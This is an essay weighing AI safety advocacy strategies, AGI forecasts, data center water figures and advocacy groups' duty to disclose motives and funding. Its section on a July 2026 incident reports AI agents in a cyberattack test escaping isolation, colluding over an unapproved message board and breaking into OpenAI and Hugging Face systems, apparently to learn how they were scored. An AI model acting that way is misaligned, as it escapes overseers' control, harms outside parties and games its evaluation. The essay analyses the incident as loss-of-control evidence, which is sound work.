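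The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI self-improvement will overcome these limits. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models that make the critics' calculations irrelevant. This reply is coherent but depends on the forecasts that the critics dispute.

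A better reply starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organizational change before causing harm. They make it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Their confidence about misuse rests instead on the claim that defenders can keep up. Slow adoption also gives little protection against loss of control inside a laboratory, because a system can escape before it has any customers. Derek Thompson, the journalist they were answering, had similarly found their framework convincing about jobs but not about danger.

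Slow adoption is a stronger reason to doubt that a small group could use AI to seize power, since an army has to adopt AI before a few people can command it through AI. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the American military was struggling to use AI at all. He guessed that connecting its equipment to a common system would take 15 to 20 years or more. A newer or smaller force might do it sooner.

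### Benchmarks and research

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It said AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Those benchmarks included ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

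Scores like these are evidence against the claim that language models had stopped improving. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted them and argued that they reveal little about how easily AI can replace a worker.

Mathematics may soon be a harder test of Narayanan's views. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's chatbot. Nobody had verified the proof. Ball had predicted a year earlier that existing methods could solve the problem. A correct proof would fit Narayanan's view that AI does best where somebody can check the answer, but it would fit less well with his claim that language models are nowhere close to the great insights of human science.

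There is only weak evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to rate the work. If a self-improvement loop had started, overall progress should be speeding up. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year, which is fast but steady. However, the early effects of a loop might take months to appear in released models.

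In a direct test, AI agents did much better at engineering than at judgment. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' own researchers rejected both results. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarizes the finding as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". That is a lot to conclude from two cases, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

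### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to one OpenAI was already selling, carried out most of this activity.

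METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes a message one agent sent before it got out: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?"

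Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI without knowing who was responsible. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20.

The incident is good evidence for the early steps of the loss-of-control pathway. A developer let AI systems act with little supervision, and the systems pursued a goal it hadn't intended, cooperated without permission and concealed what they were doing. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". The incident also casts doubt on a claim both sides had accepted in the joint statement, that AI wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods until it could do virtually everything people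 can.

But the agents aren't known to have taken the later steps of setting themselves up permanently outside OpenAI or resisting shutdown, and OpenAI contained them once it knew. Their task in the test was to attack computer systems, so they were already looking for weaknesses. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that tests of this kind had been routine for years, and the magazine describes the disclosed damage as limited. Saxe still expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point, because the models had become capable enough for a failed test to harm outsiders.

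A skeptic can reasonably call the break-in a normal accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that should be expected in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly. The remedy would then be better isolation and monitoring, as in a chemical plant. Someone who fears superintelligence would want those too, but would doubt that they'll hold against much more capable systems. The break-in doesn't show who is right about those systems.

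### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050 and beyond

The forecasts below differ partly because they define their targets differently. The joint statement defines strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered AI that would beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

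| Who | What would arrive | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major AI companies, according to Kapoor and colleagues | Automated AI research and superintelligence | 2027 or 2028 |
| The *AI 2027* authors, late 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Ball, September 2025 | General superintelligence | In 5 to 10 years, perhaps a little longer |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
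| Narayanan and Kapoor, late 2025 | AI better than people at nearly every job | Not for at least 50 years |

The median dates behind *AI 2027* were all earlier when it was published, at 2028, 2031 and 2031. The forecasting institute's experts may instead need to move their forecasts earlier, because the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

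A median of 2050 means the typical expert thinks that such AI, if it arrives this century, is as likely to come before 2050 as after. Someone with that forecast could still sensibly start working now on an international agreement on computing power, which might take a decade to negotiate, but would have little reason to support an emergency ban this year.

By the end of 2026, critics could no longer dismiss AI systems escaping their developers' control as fiction, though they could still say that nobody had shown self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress or a system that people can't stop. That evidence is enough to justify rules on testing, containment and reporting. Whether it justifies stopping development depends on how much risk a country will accept while it waits for better evidence, and technical expertise doesn't settle how much is acceptable.

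### Do real harms lend credibility to speculative ones?

A mother might tell a Senate hearing on chatbots about her son's death after months of conversations with one. If the next witness says the same companies may soon cause human extinction, the senators may give that claim some of the belief and sympathy her documented case deserves, even though it has much less evidence behind it.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complained in a 2024 essay that people launder speculation through "pseudo-quantification" when they estimate existential risk. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) worries that speculation takes over the discussion. He writes that safety concerns "hijacked" the policy debate after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and that images of rogue minds misdirect public concern. Prospect adds that anyone who argues about the probability of extinction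 accepts the industry's picture of AI as awesomely powerful.

The complaint is fair when an advocate uses the boy's death as evidence about superintelligence. His death shows that a company released a dangerous product, but it is almost no evidence about whether engineers could control a far more capable system. The experiments on whether extinction warnings distract people don't answer the complaint either, because they tested for an effect in the opposite direction.

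Sometimes, though, the two dangers call for similar fixes. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, Ball thinks suicide cases like Adam Raine's need technical fixes similar to those that would stop people from using AI to make a biological weapon. In both cases, a developer has to make a model follow its rules and detect when a conversation has become dangerous. When a witness explains how such a safeguard works, senators can judge the explanation on its merits.

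AI safety advocates also have less need for borrowed credibility since July 2026, because the break-in is direct evidence about AI systems escaping control. They can cite the boy's death to support liability and the break-in to support containment. Bender and Hanna would see the containment argument as more free advertising for OpenAI. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after the break-in. Such a pause would be expensive, which makes advertising a less plausible explanation.

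### Could drastic limits make AI more dangerous?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these things a measure does, the stronger its justification must be.

Their main example is an attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, as the world has tried to do with nuclear weapons. That effort has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was possible only because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and openly released models are only months behind the best. To enforce such a policy, a government would have to license new models and restrict open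 ones. This would give officials continuing power over what people can build and publish, and the next powerful technology would lead to calls to extend that power.

They give two examples of governments going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The US government also treated encryption software as a controlled export and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later officials undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

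Narayanan and Kapoor would make society harder to hurt rather than rely on limits. Governments could pay people to find software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders. These defenses work whoever the attacker is and whether or not AI helped. A government that relies on a single chokepoint could suddenly lose its protection if someone finds a cheaper way to train models.

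Ball worries that if regulation drives out openly released models, a few companies could control the most capable AI. He thinks a company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem for everyone else. He also expects a central AI regulator to fall under the influence of professions trying to protect their jobs. A coalition that includes those professions would make that more likely.

One of three good replies is that the second feature of an extraordinary measure fits misuse much better than loss of control. If a terrorist uses a model, limiting its developer punishes someone other than the terrorist, but if a model escapes, the developer is responsible because it built the model, ran it and failed to contain it.

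Another reply is that training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips that very few companies can make. Inspectors could therefore check compliance with a limit on training by inspecting the chips, even if they couldn't do the same for a limit on copying finished models. Better techniques will gradually weaken a training limit, but it might still give defenders years to prepare.

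The last reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede, is that resilience depends on a kind of government the United States currently lacks. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could find no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides support. They conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking, but someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may doubt there's time for that.

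Their argument from past security tools also looks weaker after July. They point out that for years automated programs have found software flaws far faster than people, and that these programs helped defenders because anyone could use them. But those programs did nothing on their own, whereas OpenAI's agents found flaws, shared them with one another and used them against a company that no one had asked them to attack.

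### Dean Ball and measures for either future

Ball looks for measures that would be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent soon. He puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he is skeptical of writing detailed rules for a technology whose shape nobody knows yet, because laws are hard to change and a bad early one could make the outcome worse.

His example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after release. Developers might achieve it by letting a model read an enormous amount of text at once, which would require little change to today's rules. Or they might let the model update its own weights as it works, which would require quite different rules. The Future of Life Institute's model bill requires a new evaluation after any substantive change to the weights, so a model that learned all day might need constant re-evaluation.

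He supports measures such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, published descriptions of how a model should behave, and screening of DNA orders. He would also aim rules at companies that spend heavily on research, because thresholds based on computing operations will soon go out of date. Some of these measures reduce both everyday harms and catastrophic risks.

Such measures appeal to many people partly because they require little of companies, which can disclose a frightening test result and carry on. In the interview, Wiblin objected that a government that waits for certainty may act too late, and that rules passed early can be tested and improved. Ball answered that a policy affecting millions of people requires more confidence than a private bet, and that people should distrust their own intuitions about AI more than they do.

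His own changes of mind show what can persuade a technical critic. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, finding its liability rules somewhat premature, but supported SB 53 in 2025. He said he changed his mind mainly because OpenAI had released a model that reasoned much better, and because he and the bill's supporters had come to understand each other. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and according to Axios he wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act." A year earlier he had thought it unlikely that a model would go rogue. His latest view deserves some caution because OpenAI has its own interests in AI policy, but he came to support SB 53 before he worked there.

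Ball supported SB 53 for reasons unrelated to children or jobs. If Ball is typical, the narrow strategy is better at winning over critics who follow the technology closely, provided its bills are modest and its claims are supported by evidence. Some parts of the broad strategy would put them off. Ball dislikes laws that protect occupations from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread through the economy, so they would probably dislike a moratorium on data centers. Critics like these are also among the people most likely to notice a false claim about how much water data centers use.

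### The joint statement of November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, included a section on why it's hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Two months later, on November 12, Asterisk published the joint statement. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

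The signatories still disagree about the long run, but they agree on 11 points, about half of which concern policy. The table lists the main shared measures. The reasons are partly inferred from what each side says elsewhere in the statement.

| Shared measure | Why it helps if AI is a normal technology | Why it helps if strong AGI is near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits during and after training | Finds faults before customers do | Finds a dangerous system before its developer relies on it |
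| Safeguards that work even if a model's goals are wrong | Limits the damage from errors and misuse | Buys time while researchers work on alignment |
| No AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | AI still makes unpredictable mistakes | A misaligned system could use the power it has |
| Whistleblower protection and legal safety for outside researchers | Exposes false claims about products | Exposes secret gains in capability |
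| Technical experts in government | Helps agencies coordinate defenses | Helps officials notice and react in time |

The requirement to audit systems during training is especially useful to AI safety advocates because it covers the months before release, which tests of children's chatbots miss. Two of the best-known critics of superintelligence fears have agreed to it.

The two sides also agree that a secret "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid gains from self-improvement, would be dangerous. Both want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an explosion but value openness anyway, so they could support the FRONTIER Act's disclosures about recursive self-improvement. They might well object to the July bill's power to suspend a model's development.

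The statement doesn't call for the most demanding policies, such as a pause, a limit on computing power or a ban on superintelligence. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as extremely important for strong AGI, because it expects other controls to fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think solving it would help, but they trust other controls more.

The statement also has a small and unusual set of signatories. Bender, Hanna and Marcus didn't sign it, and none of the signatories represents a union, a parents' group or a company. The statement shows that people with very different expectations can agree on a list of policies, but not that they would defend the same clause in a negotiation.

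### Would skeptical allies drop the measures that matter most?

Suppose a committee has a bill with three provisions: independent audits, liability for injuries to users, and a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The industry offers to accept the first two if the committee drops the third. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably consider that an improvement. Marcus might regret it. Bender and Hanna might prefer a bill with no mention of superintelligence. The AI safety advocate would then have to defend the limit alone, against allies whom reporters respect.

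These allies told her from the start that they didn't accept her premise, so they wouldn't be betraying her. Ball claims the AI ethics camp can't accept that premise because doing so would mean believing that large technology companies are about to do something meaningful. This is a guess about the camp's motives and doesn't answer its arguments. Still, it is reasonable to expect most of these critics to see a computing limit as a costly response to a problem that doesn't exist.

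Research on the two camps also gives reasons for both encouragement and caution. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two largest conferences since 2018, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. The two fields share many concerns about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance, but ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities.

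The comparison covers titles and abstracts, so it shows shared subjects more easily than shared positions. Two papers on transparency might argue for different things, such as a list of training data and a way to read a model's internal calculations. The collection also ends in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and leaves out blog posts, where safety researchers make many of their arguments.

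Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the camps deal with each other. They can attack each other, ignore each other, share a platform while working separately, or set out where they disagree and cooperate on particular problems. The exchange between Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026 included some attacks. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" before turning to his arguments. Sharing a platform is more polite and closer to what many coalitions do, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it can let problems that involve both camps go unnoticed and that it lets each camp use the other's concerns as cover without changing its own work. They prefer the fourth approach, concentrating on shared research problems, and expect this work to help connect the two communities later.

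A coalition on AI policy could agree now on what evidence would justify stricter rules later. Narayanan and Kapoor have said their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. They and the *AI 2027* team were also planning to develop measurements that would show which future is arriving. A law could require companies to report those measurements and authorize a limit on training if the measurements crossed an agreed threshold. Critics could support the law because the limit wouldn't take effect if they were right.

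Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within months of the first warning would find a conditional limit a poor substitute, because a legal process might be too slow by then. The limit would also depend on honest reporting from companies with a strong reason to stay below the threshold. Someone with this view would therefore want audits and whistleblower protection in force well before the limit could be needed, and most of the critics already support both.

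## Is it honest to recruit people through concerns that are not the advocate's own?

Narayanan and Kapoor know why the *AI 2027* team wants audits, because both sides published their reasons. A resident trying to stop a data center usually knows much less about why a stranger offers to help with her leaflets. If the stranger mainly fears that people will lose control of advanced AI, whether he is honest with her depends on which of four things he does.

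He may share her concern. If he lives nearby and expects the project to raise his electricity bill too, he has two reasons to oppose it and doesn't have to give both every time he speaks.

An advocate may want the same result as his neighbors for a different reason and say so. At a planning meeting, he could tell the board that he has no view on the water supply but wants AI developers to have fewer chips for training. Some neighbors will find this odd, but they can decide whether they want his help.

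An advocate may start with another person's concern and mention his own later, which is roughly what Sherman means by side roads. For example, he could go door to door asking about electricity bills, then invite everyone who signed up to a talk on superintelligence. Nothing he said at the door was false, but before he mentioned superintelligence, people may have given him something they would have refused had they known about it. Someone who talked to him for five minutes has lost very little, but someone who lent him her church's mailing list could reasonably feel used.

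If an advocate tells a resident that a data center will drain her town's wells, although he has read the figures and thinks it won't, he is lying, however important his real reason for opposing it is. She will then make a decision about her town based on that lie.

### How much water and electricity do data centers use?

Lying about water is tempting because people already worry about it. In September 2025, more than a hundred people spoke against a proposed data center in Howell Township, Michigan, and Understanding AI reports that almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. It also cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap, which found that water was the most common reason for local opposition given in press accounts.

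The best national estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and cover all data centers, including those that run ordinary websites. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives the laboratory's latest electricity figures. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites the laboratory's 2023 water figures. The water shares below are calculated from a national total of 132 billion gallons a day, which Willison (2025) quotes from the blogger Andy Masley. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

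| Use by US data centers | Amount | Share of US consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| Electricity, 2030 (forecast) | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) | 11.8% (range 9.5% to 15.3%) |
| Water used on site, 2023 | 17.4 billion gallons | About 0.04% |
| Water used to generate their electricity, 2023 | 211 billion gallons | About 0.4% |

Data centers use a lot of electricity, and their use is rising quickly. In the main forecast, they account for about a third of the growth in American electricity use between 2024 and 2030. They use relatively little water, though those figures are less certain. ITIF says the estimate may need adjusting, partly because it leaves out power that data centers generate for themselves. Masley's own total is only about 0.2% of national water consumption, mostly because he assigns less water to power plants.

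Even official sources can get this wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) puts data centers' direct use at about 2% of US water consumption, citing an association of water utilities. It also reports that they directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023. The two figures can't both be right, because 2% of US consumption would be more than 50 times that amount.

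A tiny share of national water use can still be a lot for one town. The same report cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data center directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households, not far short of the number in Howell, a township of 8,000 people. The amount varies greatly with the cooling system, and demand tends to peak on hot days, when other people may also need more water. So the claim that a particular data center could strain the local water system may well be true, and someone has to check it for each project, even though the claim that data centers are using up America's water is false.

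Campaigners can also mislead people with a real number. Meta has registered to use more than 23 million gallons of water a day at a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but says it will use about 1.5 million on average. A leaflet that gave only the registered amount might overstate actual use by a factor of 15. Meta has an interest in a low estimate, so a fair leaflet would give both numbers.

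### Masley's case against repeating false claims

Andy Masley writes about AI's environmental effects and is also very worried about advanced AI, so people often ask him why he doesn't let false claims about those effects stand. His examples include the claim that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water, and an influential headline that gave readers the impression that a data center's normal operation had made nearby taps run dry, when the story was about its construction. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, Masley also found that Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* cited water figures that were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

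His main argument is about trust. AI safety advocates ask people to believe extreme claims about the future that nobody can check yet, so listeners can judge the advocates only by how they handle claims that people can check. If advocates would mislead a town about water use because they think the stakes are so high, the town has good reason to suspect that they would also mislead it about superintelligence.

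He also thinks the false claims give people the wrong idea about AI. Someone who believes every prompt is a shocking waste will probably find it hard to believe that it does something powerful. She may refuse to try the models, and so never see how quickly they are improving. A movement that recruits with bad statistics will also attract people who don't question statistics, and they are poorly suited to a problem with so much uncertainty.

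Masley expects little benefit in return. He cites an estimate by Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked projects elsewhere. Developers train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. A politician who supports a ban can also look tougher on AI companies than one who wants rules for dangerous models. He makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

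That exception tests the rest of his argument. If a national moratorium could delay dangerous AI by years, an advocate might decide that a lie about water was worth it. But companies that stood to lose billions of dollars would have a strong reason to check the figures, and a legislator's staff could look them up in minutes. High stakes would therefore make a policy that depended on the lie more vulnerable.

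A commenter on Masley's essay doubts that public debate rewards honesty, since people make up stories anyway about effective altruists (whose movement is behind much AI safety funding). This may be true of social media, but lawmakers deal with the same advocates repeatedly and have more reason to remember who misled them.

Masley is warning AI safety groups, but he says that, to his knowledge, none of them spreads the false claims and that nobody senior in the field has ever asked him to stop correcting them. He also opposes shunning people who believed the claims, and would rather talk to them as friends who got one question wrong.

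A false claim about water can also hurt the residents. According to the Congressional Research Service, cooling systems that evaporate water generally use less electricity than those that don't. If a town's campaign makes a company switch to waterless cooling, the data center will need more electricity, which may be the bigger problem for that town.

### Grievances that don't depend on water

Masley believes that residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually allow data centers. That is a prediction about what residents value, and they are entitled to value quiet or farmland more than tax revenue. Their objections can be reasonable even if the water claim is wrong.

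The complaint about electricity bills is well founded in some places. Understanding AI notes that utilities sometimes pass on the cost of upgrading the grid to all their customers. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, says a single AI campus can draw as much power as a mid-sized city and mentions the health burden from the associated air pollution.

Residents can also object to how officials make the decision. A data center's contract with the local water utility may limit disclosure of prices and volumes, so residents may have to guess how much water the data center will use. If they guess too high, the company is partly to blame. They also can't expect much help from the federal government, because the Environmental Protection Agency declared in June 2026 that it wouldn't set national standards for data centers, according to a University of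 Colorado Boulder report.

An advocate can therefore help these residents without mentioning a drained aquifer, by asking for the water contract to be made public and for the company to pay for its own grid connection. He and the residents can support these demands for different reasons. Few of the groups that defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws shared the same reasons, but they still worked together.

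But different reasons can lead to different advice. Suppose the company offers to pay for the grid upgrade, publish its water use and build a park. The offer may give the residents everything they wanted, but it gives the advocate nothing, because the chips will still be there. If he urges them to reject it, they need to know why. They would expect the same disclosure from a lawyer who had another client with an interest in the case.

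### What happens when people discover a hidden backer?

People outside AI safety already find its advocates' motives hard to judge. Transformer quotes the researcher Richard Ngo as saying that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", especially when those motivations tend to produce the same results as deliberately seeking power. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Leicht worries that manufactured support will lead officials to dismiss sincere supporters in the same way.

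OpenAI has made a more specific accusation, that competitors may be funding several groups that criticized it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, its attorney Ann O'Leary says the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them." OpenAI suspected that one group was connected to Elon Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The homeowners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it. The groups also denied any ties to Musk or Meta, The Decoder reports.

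Encode, which had worked on California's SB 53, was one of the organizations OpenAI pursued. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit...* that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation.

The Tesla Place theory was plainly wrong, and none of this shows that a competitor secretly paid OpenAI's critics. But the denials come only from the groups themselves, and it is reasonable to ask who funds them, just as it would be to ask Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. Public First can answer more easily because Anthropic's support is already public. A small group that wants to protect its donors' privacy has a harder choice, since every name it withholds leaves room for a theory like OpenAI's.

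There is much better evidence of concealment on the industry side. In January 2026, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced their support for a California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so OpenAI's support was public from the start. It was also surprising, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

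The concealment came later, when a new Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups to support legislation of the same name. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* summarizes an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. The coalition did not mention OpenAI on its website or in its messages to these groups, though OpenAI was its biggest funder and, according to the Standard, its only one. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling" after learning of OpenAI's role. Futurism reports that at least two groups withdrew.

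The proposal had some good parts. KQED says it would have required annual independent safety audits, which many AI safety advocates want. But once people knew that OpenAI was paying for the coalition, they had reason to check every clause for what the company might gain. Gizmodo immediately pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that sells age verification. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. They said it protected OpenAI rather than children and would limit families' ability to sue. They might have objected anyway, but the secrecy made it harder for OpenAI to persuade anyone that it meant well.

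An accurate denial can still reduce trust. Obsolete quotes OpenAI's statement that it hasn't funded and has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future, the network that opposed strict AI regulation in the 2026 elections. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the network's main donors. A legislator who learns about his donations only after hearing the denial will probably trust OpenAI less.

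These cases mostly concern hidden money, and people may be more forgiving about a hidden motive. But AI safety groups would risk more than OpenAI. OpenAI would still have products, lawyers and billions of dollars even if nobody believed its lobbyists. A small group that warns about loss of control has little to rely on with a legislator except its expertise and her trust.

### What would a children's chatbot campaign have to disclose?

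Suppose a group campaigns for safer children's chatbots mainly because it fears that humans will lose control of AI. It doesn't have to bring up human extinction at the start of every conversation. A leaflet can be entirely about chatbots as long as it identifies its publisher and the group also discloses its main purpose and large donors, including any AI company, on its website.

Partners should hear more than that, because few parents will study a website before agreeing to help. The group should tell them its main concern before it asks for anything valuable, such as signatures on a joint letter, members' addresses or a mother's testimony about her son. It could say, "We want chatbots to be safe for children. Our biggest worry is that companies will lose control of more powerful systems, and we think the testing rules in this bill would help with both." Saying this takes about ten seconds,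 and a parent can then ask questions or decline.

Legislators need the same explanation, and a list of the provisions the group wants because it worries about loss of control. If the group asks for tests before a company uses a model internally, it shouldn't pretend that the tests are meant to protect children, who can't use the model yet. Tegmark told Canadian parliamentarians why he would start with child safety, so they could consider his advice with that plan in mind.

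The group is also responsible for what its partners publish in its name. It can't correct every parent who exaggerates at a public meeting, but it can refuse to put its logo on a leaflet that it knows is wrong. If a legislator asks about the leaflet's claim, the group should give her the right figure, even if that embarrasses an ally.

The group will lose some support if it discloses its motives. Some parents will think that fear of superintelligence is silly, and a company's lobbyists may use it to make the whole campaign look strange. The loss may be small, though, since most Americans in Shor's September 2026 survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Parents can also accept the group's help on a bill they already want without agreeing with the group.

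The group will find it hardest to disclose what it will do if the parents get their age limits and the committee drops independent testing. If it would stop campaigning, the parents should know before they spend a year relying on its staff and money. They may still want its help, but they could raise some money of their own or ask for a written promise that the group will stay until the final vote.
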